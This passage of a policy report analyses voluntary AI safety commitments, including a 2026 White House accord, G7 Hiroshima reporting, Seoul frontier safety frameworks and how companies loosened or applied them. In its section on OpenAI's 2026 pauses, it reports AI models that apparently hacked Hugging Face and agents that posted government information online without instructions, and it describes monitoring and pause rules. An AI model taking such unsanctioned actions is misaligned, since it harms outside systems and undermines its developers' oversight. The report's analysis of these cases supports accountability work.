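The board review has the weakest wording. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January.

Reporters disagree about whether the dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, but adds that it is unknown what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, says the pledges remain voluntary. Stan's description fits better, because the accord has no penalties and the timetable does not appear to have added any.

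Stan also points out that the timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and hold its board review a month later, before the auditor had reported anything. The committee would then have to judge compliance from what the company's own staff told it.

### What companies had done by early December

Anthropic and OpenAI had both brought in outside evaluators before the December meeting. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was talking to other organisations.

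OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the assessors. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Evaluators can confirm that a company has given them this much access, so the access would count as a verifiable change in conduct if the accord had caused it. The dates suggest that it did not. Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment earlier in September and had chosen Accenture by 19 September, ten days before the accord, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. It had also worked with METR on reviews of its risk reports over the previous year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's plan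 to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Competition between the two companies, after a summer of embarrassing incidents, therefore explains their behaviour better than the accord does.

The accord may even have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme does not give them the access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly does fulfil the accord, which asks only for an independent evaluator, but suspects OpenAI is retreating from the stronger promise. Other safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of what the company had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

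The first deadlines had not yet passed in early December, so it was too soon to judge whether all six companies would meet them. The January board review may provide better evidence of the accord's influence than the evaluators do, because if a board committee met by the accord's deadline to review compliance with it, that would be hard to explain without the accord. However, outsiders would need to know that the meeting had taken place, and it would show a change in procedure without showing that any model was safer.

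### Speed against enforcement

The best argument for the accord is that it was quick. The companies agreed on deadlines about nine weeks after signing, and the first deadlines fall about three months after signing. By contrast, companies have until July 2029 to comply with the EU's 2024 due diligence law. Congress was not close to passing an alternative. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

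The other advantage of voluntary measures is flexibility. They let companies try different methods, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and pursue goals other than minimizing legal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given their evaluators different kinds of access, and experience may show which works better before a legislature makes either compulsory. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord a positive step in many ways towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions unanswered.

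Two signatories, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called it a start. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Critics object mainly that nobody outside the companies can enforce the accord. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent firings at OpenAI show the danger of self-policing. The objection is serious because three of the accord's four layers consist of the company's own staff or directors. An employee who finds a failed control may be the first person able to warn anyone, and none of the four points protects employees who give such a warning. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the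 harm from AI requires legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the competitive pressures that lead developers to make unsafe decisions.

The outside auditor is the only layer that does not depend on the company's own people, but none of the accord's four points sets qualifications for an auditor or explains what "independent" means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and she has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic has written its own criteria, under which evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Another signatory could choose looser criteria and still say that it had complied.

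The speed of the accord would matter more if the companies' promises led to a law. The accord's text allows for this, but Trump still opposes federal legislation on AI safety.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies also signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them after King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland. The ten principles cover more subjects than the White House accord, including human dignity and the environment, and commit developers to systems that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind the companies, so for now they count only as a statement.

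## The G7 code of conduct and its reporting system

The Hiroshima code of conduct is a voluntary list of eleven actions for companies that develop advanced AI systems. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, agreed on it in 2023. Since February 2025, companies have been able to report publicly on how they follow it by answering an OECD questionnaire. OECD (2026) calls this reporting system the only global framework in which companies report on their efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy.

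### From a summit to a questionnaire

At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, G7 leaders told their ministers to develop a common approach to advanced AI. The leaders issued the code of conduct and a set of guiding principles on 30 October, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the AI policy advocacy group CAIDP.

Four of the eleven actions concern risks in the developer's own systems. The developer should find and reduce risks throughout a system's life, watch for vulnerabilities and misuse after release, secure its models against theft and attack, and protect personal data and intellectual property in the material it feeds into them. Another four concern openness. The developer should report publicly what its systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose its risk management policies, and help people recognise AI-generated content. The remaining three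 are to carry out safety research, apply AI to global problems such as climate change, and support international technical standards.

In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD for ways to track how companies apply the code. That summer, twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft questionnaire for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) lists seventeen organisations that helped to shape the questionnaire, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the French developer Mistral AI. The OECD opened the reporting system on 7 February 2025, and thirteen companies committed to report, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

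### How a company reports

One or two employees usually draft the report. Ema and colleagues interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to report, mostly the drafters themselves. Some had mainly reorganised public information, while others had to collect new data inside the company. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments whose answers they needed.

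The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* set out the first version of the questionnaire, which had 39 questions in seven sections. One covers how the company tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development. Another has five parts on security, including how the company protects unreleased model weights and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. Most questions are open-ended, with no limit on the length of answers. At the end, the company confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

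Before publication, OECD staff check whether the organisation is based in an eligible country, whether it has answered every question and whether its links work. They do not check the substance of the answers, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. If a developer wrote that outside experts test all its models, staff would check that the link to the testing policy worked, but not whether the tests took place. A company can also answer "not applicable", as the Canadian firm TELUS Digital did for several sections.

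The OECD then publishes the report in full and lists the company on a web page under the "HAIP Brand". It can delist a company that goes more than a year without reporting, ignores a request for more information, gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with its report. Since the OECD does not verify the answers, a journalist, regulator or employee would probably have to find a discrepancy between a company's conduct and its report before the OECD removed the company from the page.

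### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. It had 20 when it wrote its September study and 25 by the end of the year, so the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* is wrong to say that the study analysed all 25.

In May 2026 the OECD introduced Version 2.0, a simpler questionnaire that separates model developers from companies that build applications or only use AI. It combines tick-boxes with written answers and includes specific questions about AI agents. By 30 November, 35 organisations had reported under it, according to the OECD's list. Thirty-one of those reports came out on 2 October and four in November.

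The table compares the large developers. The page counts come from an appendix to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough outside assessment.

| Developer | First round, 2025 | Version 2.0, by 30 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Reported (60 pages) | Reported |
| OpenAI | Reported (30 pages) | Reported |
| Google | Reported (28 pages) | Apparently reported |
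| Amazon | Reported (23 pages) | No report, despite a pledge in May |
| Anthropic | Reported (10 pages) | Reported |
| Cohere | No report | Reported |
| Mistral AI | No report | No report, despite a pledge in May |
| Meta | No report | No report |
| xAI | No report | No report |
| Apple | No report | No report |

Meta and Mistral AI helped design the questionnaire, but neither has answered it. No Chinese developer has reported either. The rules appear to exclude them, because an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that has endorsed the OECD's recommendation on AI.

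Most of the other participants are not frontier developers. They include Japanese telecoms companies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Ten of the 35 organisations that used Version 2.0 are French, whereas no French organisation reported in the first round. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched the new version in Paris, so a host government can probably recruit participants when it tries. But most of the French participants are businesses that apply AI, and the code is mainly meant to guide developers.

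Promises to report have become less reliable. All thirteen companies that committed to report in February 2025 did so, although Amazon took until the end of October. At the launch of Version 2.0, OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use it and encouraged them to submit by 1 September. Three months after that date, only about 20 of them had a report on the list. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the others may still submit theirs.

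The annual reporting rule has not worked well. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not published a second report by the end of November 2026, more than a year after their first. Most of the others reported late, though the OECD was rewriting the questionnaire when their second reports fell due.

### What the OECD found

The first study, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, described its results as preliminary. The OECD summarised them in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Organisations reported several layers of protection, such as filtering training data, testing in secure environments and releasing systems in stages. Those developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced evaluation methods.

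Other practices were less developed. Most organisations told users when AI was involved, but few widely used watermarks or other technical markers of origin. Organisations worked more with governments and universities than with civil society. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses put much of the information in contracts that outsiders do not see.

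These findings describe what companies wrote in their reports. Because the participants had volunteered, the OECD could not determine how common a practice was in the industry. The reports were also hard to compare. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues examined, 13 covered the whole company, 10 mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one focused on models.

Some of the answers given under version 2.0 can be counted. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations that reported between June and September 2026 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that also covered the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the systems it connects to. This gap matters because the models in the security incidents of summer 2026 had reached external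 systems.

### Anthropic's answers compared with its earlier publications

A report could be useful without any outside check if it contained information that the company had not published before. Anthropic's first report, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), is a good test because it is short and its sources are easy to see. For 33 of the 39 questions, it does little more than direct readers to other pages, nearly always on the company's own Transparency Hub. For example, its answer to all five parts of the question about security is one sentence naming two sections of the hub.

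One of the other six answers is a plain "yes", to a question about whether the company uses incident reports to identify risks. Anthropic wrote something more substantial in the remaining five:

- It publishes a system card, a document on a model's abilities and tests, or an addendum with each model release.
- It is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit.
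- All staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year afterwards, and learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on severe risks.
- It has signed an agreement with other members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats.
- It uses disclaimers and reminders to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system.

Anthropic's answers to the questionnaire added almost nothing to what a diligent reader could have found elsewhere. Its legal form, system cards and disclaimers were already public. The details of staff training are the most likely to be new, but they would reveal little about the safety of a model.

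The questionnaire may have influenced the hub earlier. Anthropic was one of the organisations that helped shape the questionnaire in 2024, so it could have written parts of the hub with the questions in mind, though its answers don't show whether it did.

Another problem with the links is that Anthropic can update its hub at any time, so someone who follows them now may find different text from what Anthropic relied on in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the reports made extensive use of links, and they recommend that companies copy the relevant text into their answers instead.

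OpenAI wrote much more, but a lot of it was also available elsewhere. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) relies on the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and on system cards for earlier models. It mentions that more than 100 outside testers speaking 45 languages tried to make GPT-4o misbehave, and links to the system card that describes this. Some passages cite no earlier publication, including one on how the company sorts risks into those it can accept, must reduce or must avoid. OpenAI did not say which risks it had put in each category.

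### Whether reporting changes anything inside the company

Participants say the main benefit of reporting is often internal. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said that preparing the report had improved coordination between departments, and several participants told the OECD that it had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This is plausible because no single department can answer questions on security, copyright, staff training and incident response. The drafter has to consult several departments and may discover that two of them describe the same procedure differently.

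The evidence for this benefit comes mostly from people who wrote the reports and had some reason to think the work worthwhile. They spoke anonymously and as individuals, which makes their praise a little more credible, but no one appears to have compared the companies before and after they reported. Better coordination also does not necessarily make conduct safer. A drafter who learned that nobody was monitoring a model after its release might persuade the company to start, or might just word the answer carefully. A reader would have trouble telling which had happened because, according to Bogen and colleagues, most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or testing. The reports also described safety tests but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well the safeguards worked.

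Unverified reports can still help hold companies to account, but only when their statements are precise. If a company states publicly that it tests every model for a particular danger, an employee who knows otherwise can point to the statement, and a consumer protection agency might treat it as deceptive. A statement that the company takes "a multi-layered approach" to risk is very hard to contradict, and the questionnaire gave companies little reason to be more exact.

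Bogen and colleagues want companies to disclose whether outsiders have audited any part of a report, who the auditors were, when they did the audit, and what they found. Ema and colleagues agree that accuracy matters but would leave audits to other schemes. When they showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, some objected strongly. Participants told the OECD that ranking could leave companies worse off for being honest and discourage them from taking part. Ema and colleagues add that companies might try to raise their scores instead of becoming more open.

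The worry about honesty is reasonable for a voluntary system, since a company that admits a weakness would look worse than one that stays silent. But if nobody compares the reports, a careful company gains little from writing a good one. In *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, published on the OECD's website, Salesforce argues that reporting can be a commercial strength. That requires customers who can tell good reports from bad ones. Bogen and colleagues suspect that some companies would resist better comparisons because they could expose gaps in the companies' practices.

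CAIDP called the first reports a meaningful step, but in June 2025 it told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not give people enough legal protection and urged them to turn the principles into enforceable law.

The reports are easy to trace to the G7 code, because companies had no reason to answer the OECD's questions before it asked them. They still belong in the middle grade of evidence, since no developer appears to have changed its conduct because of the code.

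Better evidence may come from the organisations that have now reported twice, of which there are apparently sixteen, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A researcher could look for practices that appear only in a company's second report and ask when and why it adopted them, though some differences will be due to the new questions. The OECD plans another study, based on reports submitted by 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management*.

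## The safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made voluntary promises about severe risks, such as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, collected these promises and announced them as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that report under the G7 code describe how they manage risk, while those that made the Seoul commitments promised to say in advance how much risk would be intolerable and to stop work on a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

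### What the companies promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names sixteen signatories. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists four companies that joined later, bringing the total to twenty: Magic and Nvidia of the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax of China.

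The signatories began by reaffirming eight good practices, which match the eight promises to the White House in 2023 almost exactly. The new part is a procedure for severe risks, under which each company should:

1. Assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them.
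3. Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds.
4. Decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model at all if no precaution can keep the risk below it.

Each company chooses its own thresholds, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. The company should consult its home government where appropriate, explain its choice and give examples of situations it would not accept.

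Each company judges whether its own precautions are good enough, so it never has to conclude that it must stop. The signatories also said that their approaches to all the numbered promises, including the promise to stop, "may evolve". A company that changes its approach only has to publish the change and its reasons.

The commitments give neither government any power to inspect or penalise a signatory. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had also voluntarily agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The responsible British ministry said the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when Computer Weekly asked it whether voluntary promises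 were enough.

### Frameworks before and after Seoul

The companies agreed to each publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to show how they were keeping their commitments. A framework is a company's policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches a set danger level.

For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for biological and chemical risks. A model reaches the High level if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. A model reaches the Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development.

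Three signatories had published frameworks before the summit. Anthropic released the first in September 2023, OpenAI (2023) followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, a few days before the summit. In its press release, the UK government asked companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already". The Seoul commitments can't be credited for these three frameworks, though the approaching summit may have led Google DeepMind to publish sooner.

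The other nine frameworks are better evidence. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) listed only four companies with a framework. The fourth was Magic, a startup that makes coding models and had not yet signed the commitments. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, Cohere and xAI all published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, although xAI's was a draft. So many companies are unlikely to have chosen the same month by chance, and the laws that now require such frameworks took effect later. Except in Magic's case, the summit is the most likely reason these companies published when they did.

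*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six signatories that had not published a framework despite promising to: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It does not name two others, IBM and Samsung, but neither the paper nor METR lists them among the companies with a framework.

Twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) had published a safety framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, had not. This is slight evidence that the summit led companies to publish frameworks, but companies that already planned to write one had more reason to sign.

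The table shows the twelve frameworks. The middle columns use METR's December 2025 count of companies that set conditions for halting a release or halting development. The scores come from Stelling and colleagues.

| Company | First framework | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | Yes | Yes | 33% |
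| G42 | After Seoul | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | After Seoul | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | After Seoul | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | After Seoul | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | After Seoul | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | After Seoul | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | After Seoul | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | After Seoul | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | After Seoul | No | No | 8% |

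The signatories had promised to stop both development and deployment in the extreme case. Only six of the twenty had published a framework that set conditions for stopping both, and three of those six had frameworks before the summit.

### How good the frameworks are

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the practice and 100% if its treatment of the practice was exemplary. It lost marks for writing that it "may consider" a step instead of promising to take it.

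The median score was 18%. The researchers call their standard aspirational because the older industries had decades to develop their methods, so no developer could be expected to come close to 100% yet. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting their competitors' practices.

The three frameworks that predate Seoul average 29%, and the nine later ones about 16%. The summit seems to have produced thinner documents than companies had written on their own initiative, though the three early companies also had more time to revise theirs.

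The ranking depends on what an assessor measures. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind because Stelling and colleagues looked only at the text of the frameworks. AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place also needs some caution.

Companies did especially badly on the central Seoul promise, to define intolerable risk, with all twelve scoring below 25%. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's thresholds for misuse are more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But neither company says how likely such a disaster would have to be before it became intolerable, so an outsider cannot tell from these definitions whether the company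 would accept a one-in-ten chance of it or only a one-in-a-million chance.

None of the companies sets a measurable standard for its safeguards either. A company could promise, for instance, that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help would succeed. Instead, most describe safeguards they might use, or say they will develop them when they need them.

Companies also scored poorly on processes to discover new kinds of risk. Nine scored zero, and the other three scored no more than 10%. Measures against loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it, had a median score of 6%. These low scores may partly reflect the lack of a proven method for controlling very capable models.

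Gaps in oversight are harder to excuse, because other industries have long used internal auditors and risk officers. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail a senior post devoted to its framework. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Four companies shared the highest score, 50%, on the promise to stop. Meta promised to stop development if it could not reduce a critical risk, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. That condition might exclude a model no more dangerous than a competitor's. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Senior executives made the final decision at OpenAI and Anthropic.

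All these scores measure the quality of promises, whereas Wang and colleagues graded the White House signatories on what they had published about their conduct. A company could be more careful in practice than its framework requires, or could ignore the framework altogether. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests.

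### How companies loosened their frameworks

Grok 4 also shows that a developer can drop a threshold just when it starts to matter. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI published its final framework in August without them. It may not have broken a promise, because it had called the earlier version a draft, but that draft was the framework it had at the Paris deadline.

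In the final version, xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In February it had said that it would notify law enforcement immediately in some situations, but in August it said only that it "may" do so.

Google DeepMind loosened its framework in 2025 too. It had defined one danger level as an AI system that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 removed the factor of two and the dates, leaving only a comparison with "historical rates". The company also stopped naming the internal councils that review its decisions, and allowed itself to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little risk beyond what competitors' models already posed. However, version 3.0 covers more kinds of risk than most frameworks, including harmful manipulation. The Seoul signatories had promised to give reasons for changes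 in approach, but Stelling and colleagues judged that neither Google DeepMind nor xAI clearly justified the weaker wording.

OpenAI changed its release rules in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. Under the new rules, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. The old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the first change is smaller than it sounds. The second is more serious because it ties OpenAI's standards to those of its least careful competitor. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework and said it would deal with political misuse through its terms of service and monitoring. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework*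 (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

Anthropic made the clearest break. In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0, which no longer included the promise to pause unilaterally (Anthropic 2026).

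Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if careful companies stopped while others continued (Shapero, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, 2026). It also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation (Firstpost, *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). In return, it offered more openness, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for a roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports.

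The argument has some merit, because dangerous models from other companies would still exist if Anthropic stopped. But Anthropic knew it had competitors both when it made the promise in 2023 and when it signed the Seoul commitments. A promise to stop is only useful if it applies when stopping would hurt the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless.

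It is less clear whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitments. It had agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds, and a company probably could not do that without sometimes pausing alone. But the commitments allowed signatories to change their approach if they explained why, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic gave extensive public reasons. The case shows how little the commitments restrain a company that is willing to explain its changes. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July.

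### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The best evidence that a framework can stop a developer comes from OpenAI, which had pledged to pause development if its models reached the Critical level, until it had better controls. Several safety experts thought the models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had apparently reached that level (Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026)). OpenAI halted some of its research computing after the attack, but it did not rate those models Critical.

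OpenAI applied the rule to a different model, Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and do more testing before any release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant share of the work involving Astra. OpenAI was moving that work to more secure systems, starting with safety research. It had also extended its monitoring, which now used roughly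 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given any model, in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. It released Astra within days, about a month after the pause (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*).

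OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra was compatible with the Seoul commitments, which require a company to give up a model only if it cannot reduce the risk enough. But OpenAI's own leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research contributed tests of the model's behavior to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). These tests give outsiders some independent evidence about Astra, but not about the pause.

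OpenAI paused training again in late September, after its agents behaved in unexpected ways while searching US government websites. In one case, they posted already public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without instructions to do so. OpenAI said it would resume training only when confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again (The Korea Herald, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, 2026). It also pulled a planned model release, which was likely to delay GPT-6.1, according to Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026).

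These pauses departed from OpenAI's earlier practice, delayed its work and cost it money. Outsiders could see that Astra came out after the announced delay, but they have to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of what happened to its training runs. OpenAI also gave two reasons for the August pause, the Hugging Face attack and Astra's likely rating, and any company might slow down after its models had hacked another business. The slowdown on Astra is the easiest part to trace to the framework, because OpenAI announced it when it could not rule out a rating that required safeguards during development.

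The link to Seoul is much weaker. OpenAI had its framework five months before the summit, and most of the text still dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI explained the August pause, it mentioned the framework but not the summit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always planned to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI would probably have paused even if it had signed nothing in Seoul.

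OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals, which counts against the strongest version of Anthropic's argument. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and a company that had to stop for a year would face a much harder choice. In the same month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report.

By September both companies were calling for a wider slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry should give safety measures time to catch up, but that parts of his plan would require companies and governments to coordinate (The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026)). President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The Seoul commitments do not require companies to coordinate a slowdown, since each company promised to stop at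 its own threshold and none promised to stop because another had.

OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August, as its models approached or reached the framework's highest danger levels. The company said it would extend the existing safeguards. Outsiders should compare the new thresholds with the old ones, because the company has more reason to relax a threshold once its models have reached it.

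### Chinese commitments and the New Delhi pledges

Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, but none of these three Chinese developers had published a framework when Stelling and colleagues made their count. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close ties to the government. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems and support research on frontier risks.

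These promises are closer to the good practices that the Seoul signatories reaffirmed than to the procedure for stopping a dangerous model. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not joined the Seoul commitments, did make these promises. But a general promise to test models is harder for outsiders to check than a published threshold, because it doesn't specify what test result should make the company act.

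*For People, Planet, and Progress*, by Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, describes how the summits' focus shifted from existential risk at Bletchley Park to the practical effects of AI at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which companies made at the India summit, reflect this shift.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments consist of two voluntary pledges. In the first, companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems (Fortune, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). Governments want this information as evidence of how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity. In the second, companies agreed to strengthen the testing of models in different languages and local settings. The Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket took part alongside global companies,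 according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

Multilingual testing is somewhat relevant to safety, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi. But neither pledge requires a company to set a danger level or hold back a model. It is easy to check whether a company has published usage data, but it will be difficult to tell whether it did so because of the pledge. In 2025, before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies of how people use their models. A first report from a company that had never released such figures would be better evidence that the pledge had an effect.

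## Frontier safety duties in EU and California law

The European Union and California have turned parts of the 2024 Seoul commitments into law. Both now require large AI developers to manage severe risks and report serious incidents to a public authority, and developers that fail to do so face fines. The EU's requirements come from its AI Act, which it also plans to use to implement the Council of Europe's AI treaty. California's come from SB 53, a 2025 statute.

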